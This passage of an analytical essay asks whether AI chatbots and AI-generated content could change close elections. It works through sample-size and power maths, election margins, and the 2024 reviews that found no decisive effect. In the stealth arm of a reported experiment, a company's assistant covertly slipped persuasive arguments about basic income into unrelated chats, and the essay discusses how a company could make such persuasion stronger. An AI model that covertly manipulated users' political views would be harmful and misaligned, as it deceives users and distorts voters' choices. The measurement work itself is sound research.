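Low exposure explains only part of the gap. Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations among the exposed, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136. This is still about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. For the hypothetical vote, the same calculation gives an effect of about 2 points, with an interval from roughly −3 to 7.

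The hidden arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as people with few openings, but it didn't persuade them more. This suggests that repeating a brief aside can't replace a real discussion.

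The effect of the hidden arguments may also have faded before the survey. People answered the questions just after the open conversation, but they could have seen a hidden argument weeks earlier. Among the 24 percent who had a suitable conversation within a day of the survey, the stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues caution that this isn't a proper experimental estimate, because participants' own behavior determined who was in that group.

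The assistant could persuade people who discussed a subject with it. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Given similar instructions, it moved their opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. But in ordinary use, few people wanted to talk about the subject.

#### What it means for a close election

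A 1-point effect could still matter if enough people used the same chatbot. About a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). If they all used one company's chatbot and made up a quarter of voters, the break-even effect for a 1-point margin would be 2 points. That is twice the best estimate but within its interval. For a margin as small as Peru's, the break-even effect would be 0.54 points, so the best estimate of 1 point would be enough to change the result.

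An election would probably be harder to influence than opinion on basic income. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on polarized issues or in prominent elections, where people hold firmer views. A chatbot would also have fewer opportunities to persuade people. Abortion came up in 0.04 percent of conversations on their platform and immigration in 0.3 percent, compared with 1.8 percent for economic problems. The payments and suggested topics probably created more opportunities than ordinary use would.

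Other limits suggest the experiment understated how persuasive a company's chatbot could be. The instructions were deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not train the models to be more persuasive, as a determined company could. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before the experiment and knew they might see persuasive information. A company could also favor one party across many subjects instead of arguing about one policy, though this would give outsiders who repeatedly sent the chatbot the same questions more chances to notice.

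Although the persuasion was mild, the stealth group was more likely than the control group to say that the assistant felt biased and was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, at 0.11 to 0.13 standard deviations, and the stealth group did not use the assistant detectably less during the experiment. But participants earned money for using it, so their usage is weak evidence of what ordinary customers would do.

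### How often voters ask chatbots about elections

A chatbot is most likely to influence voters when they bring up politics themselves. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports the survey behind the figure of 8 percent of US adults. Pew surveyed 5,273 people between October 12 and 18, with a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points.

*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that 76 percent of people who used chatbots for election information looked for candidates' positions and 71 percent checked things they had heard elsewhere. Forty percent, or about 3 percent of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to decide whom to vote for. If only those people were open to influence, a chatbot would have to change the votes of a net 16 percent of them to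 reverse a 1-point margin.

The share among actual voters may be lower, because older Americans vote more and only 4 percent of them used chatbots for election information, compared with 11 percent of adults under 50. On the other hand, the survey ended more than two weeks before the election, so it missed anyone who first used a chatbot for this after that. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May poll in which 15 percent of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots. Plans are weak evidence of what people later do, but some of these voters may have waited until they had their ballots.

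Conversation records support the idea that people's use of chatbots for election questions rises late in a campaign. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week of September. Of these, 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, 0.51 percent were specifically about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent, or roughly 25, asked whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that by Election Day, more than 5 percent of conversations were about elections or voting.

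These percentages are shares of conversations, not of people, so they can understate how many people chatbots reach. If someone has 100 conversations with a chatbot in a month and asks about the election in one of them, only 1 percent of their conversations are about the election, but the chatbot has still reached that voter. The figures are therefore compatible with Pew's 8 percent.

Bode and Groome report similar findings from Jonathan Nagler, who co-directs a research center on AI and politics at New York University and examined questions to Grok and ChatGPT. Between 5 and 18 percent were political, depending on the dataset, and people asked for facts much more often than for judgments. But factual answers can also influence votes, since any description of two candidates' positions includes some details and leaves out others. Such an answer may be more persuasive because the voter asked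 for it.

People asked Claude for help with a decision much more often in judicial races and ballot measures. Voters in these contests often lack a party label to guide them, and Kalla and Broockman found that ordinary campaigns changed far more votes on ballot measures than in general elections. If chatbots' answers do change results, they are more likely to do so in these contests than in a race for president or governor.

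Chatbots could affect turnout by making mistakes. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, found that their answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate about 92 to 95 percent of the time. In the Pew survey, 40 percent of those who used chatbots for election information asked about registration, polling places or postal voting. If each asked one question and 5 to 8 percent of the answers were wrong, about two in every 1,000 adults got a wrong answer. Many of these mistakes would be harmless or easy to discover, and the rest would change a result only if they kept more of one candidate's supporters from voting than of the other's. Greene found more errors in Spanish than in English, so the mistakes may not affect both sides equally.

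### Search summaries, images and posts

Many more people see AI-generated answers in search engines than ask chatbots about elections. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77 percent of US adults see these summaries at least sometimes. The figure covers searches on any subject, so it is an upper limit on how many saw summaries about an election. If a summary reached that share of voters, it would need to switch the votes of a net 0.65 percent of those who saw it to reverse a 1-point margin.

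There is much less evidence on how many people see AI-made political images, videos and posts. Surveys can't easily measure this, because people would have to recognize the material as AI-made. In their paper on the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that AI writes a growing share of social media posts, including in political forums. But that share doesn't show how many people see the posts, because that depends on which ones the platforms promote. Similarly, spending on AI-made ads in 2026 doesn't show how many different voters saw them.

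This gap matters because messages may differ far more in reach than in persuasiveness, as Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average. An ordinary message with a huge audience will therefore usually have a larger total effect than a highly persuasive one with an ordinary audience.

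The evidence on campaign ads fits this argument well, since ads were commonly only about 50 percent more or less persuasive than average. The argument is weaker when it compares different kinds of contact, because a large difference in persuasiveness can make up for a very large difference in reach. Late campaign contact changes vote choice by about 0.13 percentage points, so contacting half of all voters would switch the votes of 0.065 percent of all voters. If chatbot conversations switched the votes of 5 percent of the people who had them, they would need to reach only 1.3 percent of voters to match that.

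The open conversation about basic income had an even larger effect. If it moved votes for a candidate by the same 21 points, and the effect lasted, reaching 2.4 percent of voters would reverse a 1-point margin. With the stealth effect of 1 point, half of all voters would need to use the assistant. A company that wants the larger effect has to find people willing to discuss the election at length. Velez and colleagues expect those people to be the most politically engaged, whose views are usually the hardest to change.

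## How small an effect a study can detect

An effect of 1 percentage point could decide a close election. In Velez and colleagues' experiment on hidden persuasion, 3,160 people used a chatbot for two months, but that was far too few people to have much chance of detecting an effect that small.

A study can report an effect that doesn't exist or miss one that does. To limit false alarms, researchers call a result statistically significant only if chance would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time when there is no true effect. Power is the chance of getting a significant result when there is a true effect of a given size. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect for which power reaches a chosen level, usually 80 percent, which means one study in five would still miss an effect of that size.

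### The sample-size formula

Suppose researchers randomly divide voters into two groups of n people, show one group a message, and later ask everyone whether they voted for a certain candidate. If a share p of them did, the difference between the groups has a standard error of

SE = √(2p(1 − p) / n)

If p is 50 percent and each group has 10,000 people, this comes to 0.7 percentage points, as in the imaginary experiment with 20,000 voters.

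To be significant, an estimate has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, chance would push the estimate below that line half the time. For the estimate to clear the line 80 percent of the time, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors away. The minimum detectable effect is therefore about 2.8 standard errors, the same multiple as in the World Bank's *Why ex-post power using estimated effect sizes is bad*. Setting the effect δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

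n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p) / δ²

In an evenly divided electorate, a study needs 3.92/δ² people in each group to detect an effect of size δ. That is about 39,200 people per group for an effect of 1 percentage point (δ = 0.01) and 3.92 million for an effect of 0.1 points. Detecting an effect one-tenth the size takes 100 times as many people because δ is squared.

The number of people needed is largest when p is 50 percent. If 90 percent of people made the same choice, about a third as many would be enough. This makes evenly divided races, where a small effect could matter, the hardest to study.

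### What changes the number

Researchers need a smaller sample if they survey people before the message as well as after it. Most differences between voters after a campaign existed before it, and researchers can subtract the part they can predict from the earlier answers. If those answers explain a share R² of the variation in the later ones, the required sample falls to 1 − R² times its original size.

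Broockman, Kalla and Sekhon (2017), in *The Design of Field Experiments With Survey Outcomes*, show how much the required sample size depends on what researchers know about people. Commercial and administrative data predicted presidential vote choice with an R² of only 0.005, which reduces the required sample by half a percent. In their own canvassing experiment on abortion, a single survey question had an average R² of 0.25, and an index of several questions had an R² of 0.81. At 0.81, detecting a 1-point effect would take about 7,450 people per group instead of 39,200.

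Incomplete exposure has the opposite effect. If only a share c of the people assigned to a message receive it, the difference between the groups is multiplied by c and the required sample by 1/c². J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research network that runs randomized trials, gives an example in which half the group takes part, which quadruples the required sample. Broockman and colleagues consider canvassers who reach 20 percent of their list and move those people by 5 points. The whole group then moves by 1 point, and detecting that takes about 80,000 survey responses, compared with 3,200 if the canvassers could reach everyone.

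Researchers can avoid much of this penalty if they know who in the comparison group would have received the message. Canvassers can find out by having placebo conversations with that group, as in Kalla and Broockman's studies. The researchers then compare only the people who answered the door, so the number they have to assign grows by a factor of 1/c instead of 1/c², where c is the contact rate. At a 20 percent contact rate, they need to assign 16,000 people instead of 80,000.

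Assigning whole areas raises the required sample size again, because neighbors tend to vote alike and each additional neighbor adds less information. The sample size must be multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of people studied in each area and ρ is the correlation between their votes. With 50 people per area and a correlation of only 0.07, researchers need more than four times as many people. The Florida experiment with Facebook videos assigned 210 ZIP codes and had a standard error of 0.85 points, about what researchers would get by assigning 14,000 voters individually and learning how each one voted.

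Better designs can cut costs greatly, but detecting tiny effects is still expensive. Broockman and colleagues calculate that combining online surveys, a survey before the message, several questions on each subject and a placebo conversation could cut the variable cost of a canvassing experiment from over $1 million to about $20,000. That figure is based on a target standard error of 0.045 standard deviations, which for an evenly split vote gives a minimum detectable effect of about 6.3 percentage points. Detecting a 1-point effect would take about 40 times as many people, or roughly $800,000 at the same cost per person.

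### A worked example from Peru

Suppose AI-generated content reached 10 percent of the voters in Peru's run-off, where the margin was 0.27 points. The break-even effect for switching was 1.35 points. If researchers had planned an experiment to detect an effect of that size, the number of people they needed would have depended on the design:

1. **They can identify everyone who would receive the content, in both groups.** They need 3.92/0.0135², or about 21,500 people per group.
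2. **They can't identify these people.** Only one person in ten receives the content, so the average change across the group is 0.135 points. The sample grows a hundredfold, to 2.15 million per group.
3. **They also survey everyone beforehand, with an R² of 0.81.** The number falls to about 409,000 per group.
4. **They have to assign whole neighborhoods.** With 50 people surveyed in each and a remaining correlation of 0.07, the number rises again to about 1.8 million per group.

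The third design needs about 817,000 people to complete both surveys. In the United States, Broockman and colleagues got responses from about 7 percent of the people they invited to a first online survey and from 75 percent of those they invited back. At those rates, researchers would have to invite 15.6 million people in Peru, where only 18.4 million cast valid votes.

To reverse a result, content has to switch votes equal to half the margin. If it reaches fewer voters, it has to switch a larger share of them, but the average change across the electorate stays the same. Researchers who can't tell who would receive the content have to measure that average, so the sample they need doesn't depend on the content's reach.

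This limits what any experiment can show about a small race. Even if every voter took part, half of them were randomly kept from seeing the content, and researchers somehow learned how everyone voted, the smallest lead whose reversal they could reliably detect would be about 5.6 × √V votes, where V is the number of voters. For Peru's run-off, that is about 24,000 votes, less than the actual lead of 49,641. For Minnesota's 1st District, with roughly 320,000 votes, it is about 3,200, but the actual lead was 317. If a survey beforehand predicted votes with an R² of 0.81, the limit would fall to about 1,400 votes, still more than four times the lead.

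An experiment confined to a race as small and close as the one in Minnesota could miss an effect that changed the winner, even if nobody refused to take part. Evidence would have to come from studies of similar content elsewhere.

### What the existing experiments could have detected

The next table converts published standard errors into minimum detectable effects, in percentage points. The last column gives the margin that an effect of that size could reverse if every voter were assigned to get the message and, for turnout effects, if everyone affected supported the same candidate.

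| Study and outcome | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Margin it could reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acronym's online ads, turnout | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Late campaign contact, 40 studies combined, vote choice | 0.21 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Removing Facebook ads, vote choice | 0.55 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Florida Facebook videos, vote share | 0.85 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Removing Facebook ads, turnout in official records | 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
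| Hidden chatbot persuasion, vote on basic income | 1.36 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Open chatbot conversation, vote on basic income | 2.06 | 5.8 | 11.5 |

Allcott and colleagues measure vote choice on a scale where a switched vote counts twice, so their standard error of 0.011 equals 1.1 percentage points of margin, or 0.55 percentage points of vote switching.

None of these studies could reliably detect the smallest effect that would have reversed Peru's 0.27-point margin if every voter had been assigned the message. When the content reaches fewer people, the effect on each person must be larger to reverse the result, which makes it easier to detect. At a reach of 10 percent, the effect needed in Peru was 1.35 points if voters switched candidates and 2.7 points if they abstained. The combined studies of late contact were sensitive enough to detect the switching effect and the Acronym experiment the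 abstention effect, but neither chatbot result was nearly precise enough.

Velez and colleagues would have needed about 37,000 people to complete the final survey to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of 1 point on the vote about basic income. Only 2,566 did, so the smallest effect they had that chance of detecting was 3.8 points, or 3.4 with their planned one-sided test. These figures are averages for everyone assigned to the hidden persuasion. Assignment raised the share who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the minimum detectable effect among the exposed is about 7.5 points.

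Studies can also end up less precise than planned. Allcott and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a 1.5-point effect on self-reported turnout among Facebook users. When turnout was measured from official voting records, the smallest effect the study could detect was about 3 points.

A study can rule out effects smaller than its minimum detectable effect if its estimate falls near zero. The Acronym experiment's 95 percent interval excludes any increase in turnout above 0.17 points, half the smallest effect it could reliably detect. The minimum detectable effect measures a study's sensitivity regardless of its result, so readers need it to judge whether the study was worth running. They also need the confidence interval, which depends on the estimate as well, to know which effects the study ruled out.

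### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

An equivalence test can establish that an effect is small, which a nonsignificant result alone can't. Researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter, then test whether they can reject effects at least that large in each direction. If they can reject both at the 5 percent level, they conclude that the true effect lies between these two values. This is the same as checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between them.

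Aggarwal and colleagues used bounds of a third of a point on either side of zero. Their estimate of −0.06 was about 2.3 standard errors above the lower bound and 3.3 below the upper one. Their reported P value of 0.013 comes from the lower bound, which is closer to the estimate.

They call this range "very narrow", but whether it is narrow enough to rule out a changed result depends on the race. Ads that lowered turnout by a third of a percentage point would have had to target 6.9 million Hillary Clinton supporters to reduce her Wisconsin vote by 23,000, and the state has fewer than 6.9 million residents. In Minnesota's 1st District, the same effect on about 95,000 supporters of one candidate would have reversed the result.

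Researchers need to choose the bounds before they see the results, since almost any study can pass with wide enough bounds. The 90 percent interval for the hidden chatbot's effect on the vote is −1.2 to 3.2 points, so the study would pass with a bound of 4 points but fail with a bound of 3.

Showing that an effect is smaller than a given size takes slightly more people than detecting an effect of that size. If the true effect is zero and half the voters support each side, researchers need about 4.28/b² people per group for an 80 percent chance of showing that the effect is between −b and b, where b is a proportion. An average change of 0.135 percentage points would have reversed Peru's run-off. With that as the bound (b = 0.00135), researchers would need about 2.35 million people per group.

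### When a weak study finds something

A small study that gets a significant result will probably exaggerate the effect. Suppose hidden persuasion moves the vote by 1 point and researchers run the chatbot experiment many times, each with a standard error of 1.36 points. Only estimates of at least 2.7 points in either direction would be significant. About 11 percent of the experiments would produce a significant estimate, and those estimates would average about 3.3 points in size, more than three times the true effect. Around 3 percent of the significant estimates would have the wrong sign.

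The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin call this overstatement the exaggeration factor. It can arise without anyone cheating. If journals and journalists pay attention mainly to significant results, the public will hear about the estimates that came out large by chance and not the rest.

The early campaign effects that Kalla and Broockman collected may be somewhat exaggerated. The Ohio canvassing estimate was 5.9 points with a standard error of 2.4, so an estimate below 4.7 would not have been significant. If the true effect had been 2 points, the significant results from studies of this precision would average about 5.9 points. This is a reason to expect a true effect below the published figure, though it doesn't show that the effect was 2 points. Part of the later fading could also be due to a first estimate that was high by chance, followed by a more typical one.

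People sometimes defend a striking result by calculating the study's power from its own estimated effect. Gelman (2018), in *Don’t calculate post-hoc power using observed estimate of effect size*, objects that the estimate is too noisy for this. The World Bank article demonstrates the problem with 10,000 simulated experiments on 800 people each. The true effect was 0.05 standard deviations, which each experiment had an 11 percent chance of detecting. One estimate was −0.19. Someone who took it as the true effect would have calculated 78 percent power and confidently reported that a helpful program did harm. The minimum detectable effect is a safer guide because it uses only the standard error, which varies much less from one experiment to the next than the estimate does.

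### Advertisers have the same problem

Companies that advertise online can often see who bought what, but still struggle to measure whether their ads work. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 experiments in which large US retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on ads.

In their typical retail campaign, ads cost 14 cents per person. To earn a 25 percent return, the ads had to raise average sales by 35 cents per person. Sales over the period averaged $7 per person, but most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot, so the standard deviation was $75. A campaign this profitable would explain only about 5 millionths of the variation in sales. An experiment with 200,000 people would fail to detect any effect of the ads 74 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for one with 2 million. Telling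 a 15 percent return from a 5 percent loss would usually take at least hundreds of millions of person-weeks of data.

The published version of *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) reports that the median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a company might be unable to tell whether it had lost half its money or made a healthy profit.

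Votes vary less than sales because each person can cast at most one. In the typical campaign, the 35 cents amounted to 0.0047 standard deviations of sales. An average change of 1 percentage point in an evenly divided vote is 0.02 standard deviations, which is much easier to detect. But the 0.135-point change that would have reversed Peru's run-off is 0.0027 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about three times as many people as detecting the retailer's profit. The retailer can also look up its sales and run another campaign next month.

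Lewis and Rao think this lack of information explains why otherwise similar firms spend very different amounts on advertising. If firms can't tell what works, those that waste money have little reason to stop. The same is probably true of political campaigns, so the $187 million they spent promoting AI-generated ads in 2026 is poor evidence that the ads won votes.

### Why polls and official results are weaker still

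Commentators often compare polls from before and after a deepfake spreads. Two polls of 1,000 people each can reliably detect a change in a candidate's support only if it is at least 6.3 points. A video that reached 10 percent of voters and switched a net 5 percent of them would change the candidate's support by half a point. Each poll would need about 157,000 respondents to reliably detect a change that small.

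Sampling is also only one source of polling error. Some kinds of voters are less willing to answer, and pollsters have to guess who will turn out. When several pollsters make the same mistake, averaging their polls doesn't remove it. A 2-point error in the final polls could hide a decisive AI effect or create the appearance of one. Interviewing the same people twice reduces the sampling error, but researchers still wouldn't know how those people's answers would have changed without the video.

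Official results have no sampling error, but they change from one election to the next for many reasons. Suppose that, apart from any national trend, the change in a party's vote share typically differs by 3 points from one district to another because of local candidates, scandals and factory closures. A single district where AI-generated content circulated would have to depart from the trend by about 8.4 points before the change stood out reliably. To detect an average effect of half a point, researchers would need about 565 districts with the content and another 565 without it, but the US House has only 435 districts in total.

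The other problem is that campaigns choose where to send their content, and more data can't fix that. Aggarwal and colleagues note that comparisons between places are misleading because campaigns tend to buy ads in competitive districts. Those districts also attract stronger candidates, more volunteers and more news coverage, any of which could move votes or turnout. Adding more districts would only let researchers measure the combined effect more precisely.

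Tiny differences between the places are enough to spoil the comparison. Lewis and Rao describe an ad so cheap that it pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. They write that if the people who saw the ad were already 10 percent more likely to buy, that difference would be 600 times as large as the ad's effect. This is correct if they mean 10 percentage points. If they mean a relative difference of 10 percent, and the purchase rate is 5 percent, the difference would be 30 times as large as the effect, which is still far too large for the comparison to be useful.

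In Peru's run-off, content that switched just enough votes to decide the result would explain about 2 millionths of the variation in how people voted. Researchers comparing places after the election would have to be sure they had not overlooked any other influence even that small.

### When combining studies helps

Because single studies are so imprecise, it helps to combine them. The pooled estimate from 16 equally precise experiments has a quarter of the standard error of a single experiment. About 15 experiments like the one on hidden persuasion would be enough to detect a 1-point effect on the vote.

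Several studies that each find no significant effect can show one when combined. Allcott and colleagues list six experiments on online political ads, including their own, and convert each result into net votes per 1,000 ad views. With their broader definition of a presidential ad, none of the six estimates is statistically significant. The precision-weighted average is 0.44 net votes per 1,000 views, with an interval from about 0.07 to 0.80, which excludes zero. If that rate held in Minnesota's 1st District, one side would need about 720,000 extra views, or roughly two per voter, to gain 317 net votes.

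This average should be read cautiously because more than four-fifths of it comes from the experiment that removed ads from Facebook. Without that experiment, the interval includes zero. Kalla and Broockman's average for late campaign contact also depends on one study, a very precise mailing experiment. Leaving it out raises the minimum detectable effect from 0.6 points to about 1.1.

Precision weighting can also hide a real difference between elections. The estimate for Facebook ads in Mexico's municipal elections, 23 votes per 1,000 views, is so imprecise that it gets less than a thousandth of the weight in the combined average. If ads worked 50 times better in Mexican towns than in a US presidential race, the average would hardly change and would greatly understate their effect in the towns.

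The more a message's effect varies between elections, the less accurate the average is as an estimate for any one of them. Suppose the effect averages 1 point and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. Researchers could learn the average almost exactly from a thousand experiments, but the true effect would be above 2 points in about one election in six, and the message would backfire in another one in six. To narrow that range, they would need to learn which features of an election make the message work, such as whether the ballot has party labels or how much voters already know about the candidates. That would take experiments in many kinds of elections, but most existing experiments come from the United States.

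## What the null findings of 2024 support

After the 2024 elections, researchers and technology companies reviewed the AI-generated content they knew about and reported no clear sign that it had changed a result. These reviews counted pieces of content and didn't measure its effect on votes, though people often cite them as if they had measured that effect and found it close to zero.

### What each review counted

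Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, counted viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the UK, French and European Parliament elections in June and July 2024. They confirmed 16 in the UK campaign, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024), and 11 in the EU and French elections combined, according to a summary by Europarabct, a website on security policy.

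In an earlier report, the institute counted elections instead and found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. That figure is hard to interpret because an election counts as free of interference if nobody found any. Finding it takes journalists and fact-checkers, and some countries have few of either.

Kapoor and Narayanan analyzed 78 cases for the Knight First Amendment Institute, drawn from WIRED magazine's database of AI use in elections worldwide. Half the cases involved no intent to deceive. Venezuelan journalists, for example, used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. The other half amounts to about 39 deceptive cases worldwide. The Turing researchers found 27 viral cases in a few European campaigns alone, so unless the two teams used very different definitions, WIRED's database must have missed many cases.

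Other trackers reached similar totals, but they could all have missed most of what existed. The overlap between their lists would be better evidence of how much they missed. If two trackers search independently and each finds 78 items, with 60 in common, the standard estimate of the total is 78 × 78 / 60, or about 101. With only 20 in common, it is about 304. If the trackers rely on the same news stories, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low.

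Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, counted fact-checks in its review of 2024, a year in which as many as two billion people could vote (Clegg, *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*, 2024). During major election periods, ratings of AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation (Axios, *Elections dodge deepfake threat*, 2024).

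As worded, this percentage is a share of all the misinformation that Meta's partners checked, whatever the subject. If only a fifth of that was political, AI content could have made up almost 5 percent of the political part. Each rating also counts once, whether ten people or ten million saw the post. Meta exempted politicians' own posts from fact-checking, and its partners couldn't see private messages.

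NPR (2024) describes content that such a count could easily leave out. In Indonesia, a deputy chairman of the Golkar party openly posted a video in which an AI version of the late dictator Suharto endorsed the party's candidates. In Jaipur, India, a trader's friends forwarded him AI-generated memes. Fact-checkers have little reason to rate an open endorsement, and they are unlikely to see memes that friends send each other.

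Companies also report the covert operations they catch. The Ash Center's *The Apocalypse That Wasn't* recounts that OpenAI used its own models to disrupt an Iranian operation that aimed to sow division before the US election. OpenAI said at the time that most of the operation's social media posts got few or no likes, shares or comments. Meta caught several covert attempts to use deepfakes and said the volumes were low.

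*AI-pocalypse Now?* (Carr and Köhler, 2024) adds a China-based operation before Taiwan's January election, which used deepfake videos to promote hoaxes such as a "secret history" of the outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen. Microsoft called it the first case it had confirmed of a state using AI-generated material to influence a foreign election. Carr and Köhler observe that people quickly uncovered the deceptions in both Taiwan and New Hampshire. That is encouraging, but a list of known operations includes only those that somebody uncovered, so a company that catches 20 doesn't know how many it missed.

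### Items without a comparison group

To estimate an effect on votes, researchers need to know how similar people voted without the content, and an inventory of such content doesn't include that information. A fake video that switched 30,000 votes in a swing state would add one entry to the inventory, the same as a video that switched none.

The Alan Turing Institute told a UK parliamentary committee that it had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated mis- or disinformation meaningfully affected results across 2024. IET and Europarabct made a stronger claim in their summaries of the institute's European study, that AI content did not meaningfully affect the elections studied. A reader who sees only the summaries would think the researchers had shown there was no effect.

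The institute gives two reasons for its finding. There was little misleading AI content compared with other misleading content, such as false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. These are good reasons to expect a small effect, but they are not measurements of it.

Other reviewers were more tentative. The Ash Center's review described it as unclear whether the many incidents of 2024 had any real effect. Tech Brew's *What happened to the 'AI election'?* (2024) found little clear evidence of an impact in the United States and reported that some experts thought the full story was still unknown.

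### What the counts do establish

The inventories are good evidence against the most common prediction, a flood of convincing fakes. A flood would have been conspicuous, and journalists, fact-checkers and platforms were all looking for one. They found a modest number of AI-generated items, few of which spread widely and many of which weren't meant to deceive.

If researchers know roughly how many voters a particular item reached, they can estimate an upper limit on how far it moved the margin. Under the break-even formula, the change in the margin is twice the number of voters reached times the net share of them whose votes the item switched. Using high estimates for both gives the upper limit.

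About 28.8 million people voted in the UK election. A video with a million views during the campaign would have reached 3.5 percent of them if every view came from a different voter. The top of Kalla and Broockman's interval for the effect of late campaign contact in US general elections is 0.55 percentage points. With an effect that large, the video would have moved the margin by at most 0.04 points.

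A change of 0.04 percentage points could not have changed the government. Labour won more than 400 of the 650 seats and would have had to lose more than 80 of them to lose its majority. But in Hendon, in north London, Labour won by 15 votes out of about 41,000. A change of 0.04 points there is about 16 votes, which might have changed who won the seat.

The limit is only as accurate as the assumed effect, and a fake that accuses a candidate of a crime might do more damage than a leaflet. If the video had switched the votes of 5 percent of its viewers, it would have moved the margin by 0.35 points, or about 140 votes in Hendon, and Labour would still have won the national election comfortably.

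In the US presidential election, Kamala Harris's easiest route to victory was to win Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania, where Donald Trump's largest lead was 1.7 points, in Pennsylvania. If every voter in Pennsylvania had seen a pro-Trump message that switched a net 0.55 percent of them, the margin would have moved by 1.1 points, too little to account for his lead there.

In Indonesia, AI-generated content could have changed the outcome only if its effect was very large. Prabowo Subianto won the presidency with about 59 percent of the vote and needed just over 50 percent to avoid a run-off. If half of all voters saw AI-generated content that favored him, it would have had to win over a net 17 percent of them to account for his first-round win.

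Each of these limits applies to a single item. Sixteen videos like the one in the UK example could together have moved the margin by up to 0.6 points if they all favored the same side and each changed different people's votes. That is unlikely, since most viral political videos probably reach largely the same people, but an inventory can't rule it out without data on who saw which videos.

The limits also don't cover content that nobody found. Reviewers mostly find images, audio and video, because AI-written text looks like any other text. They also pay more attention to national campaigns than to local ones.

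The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us* describes a school board race near Columbus, Ohio. Three Republican-endorsed men released AI-generated clips in which their three Democratic-backed opponents, all women, appeared to say outrageous things. The men lost. A few dozen votes might decide a local race like this, and a national review could easily miss it.

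### How far a null finding should move belief

How much a null finding should change someone's mind depends on how likely the search was to detect a real effect. Suppose AI-generated content decided 100 of 1,000 elections, so the starting probability for any one election is 10 percent. Researchers examine all 1,000 with a method that detects a decisive effect 10 percent of the time and never reports one that isn't there. They identify 10 of the 100 cases and find nothing in the other 990 elections. AI-generated content decided 90 of those 990, so a null finding lowers the probability for an election only from 10 percent to about 9 percent.

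If AI-generated content had decided 100 of 1,000 elections, researchers using a method that catches 80 percent of decisive effects would miss 20 of those 100. With no false positives, they would find nothing in 920 elections, and AI would have decided 20 of these, or about 2 percent.

In general, if p is the starting probability and s is the chance that the search would catch a decisive effect, the probability after a search that finds nothing is

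p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

The table gives this probability, in percent, for three starting points.

| Starting probability | Search catches 10% | Search catches 50% | Search catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 9.1 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 47.4 | 33.3 | 16.7 |

For an inventory, s is the chance that the reviewers find the content multiplied by the chance that they then recognize that it decided the election. If the first chance is 80 percent and the second is 12.5 percent, s is 10 percent.

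Both chances are high for a viral deepfake that cuts a candidate's support by ten points, and low for thousands of chatbot conversations that move a close race by half a point. The 2024 reviews should therefore be much more reassuring about spectacular fakes than about small, scattered effects.

Additional reviews that find no decisive effect add little evidence if they rely on the same sources. Suppose the probability of a decisive effect is initially 10 percent, and each search has a 10 percent chance of detecting one. Ten independent searches that found nothing would lower the probability to 3.7 percent. If all ten relied on the same news reports, it would stay near 9 percent, about where a single search would leave it. Many of the 2024 reviews discuss the same few incidents, such as the fake Biden call.

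A starting probability of 10 percent is also much too high for most elections, because most aren't close. The reviews are most useful for races that were close enough for AI to matter, but they are least likely to detect a decisive effect there.

### The Russian accounts of 2016

Researchers can learn more when they link exposure to individual voters, as earlier research on Russian influence shows. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election* (2023), Eady and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users more than once during the campaign and matched each person's answers to the posts from Russian accounts that could have appeared in their feed. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

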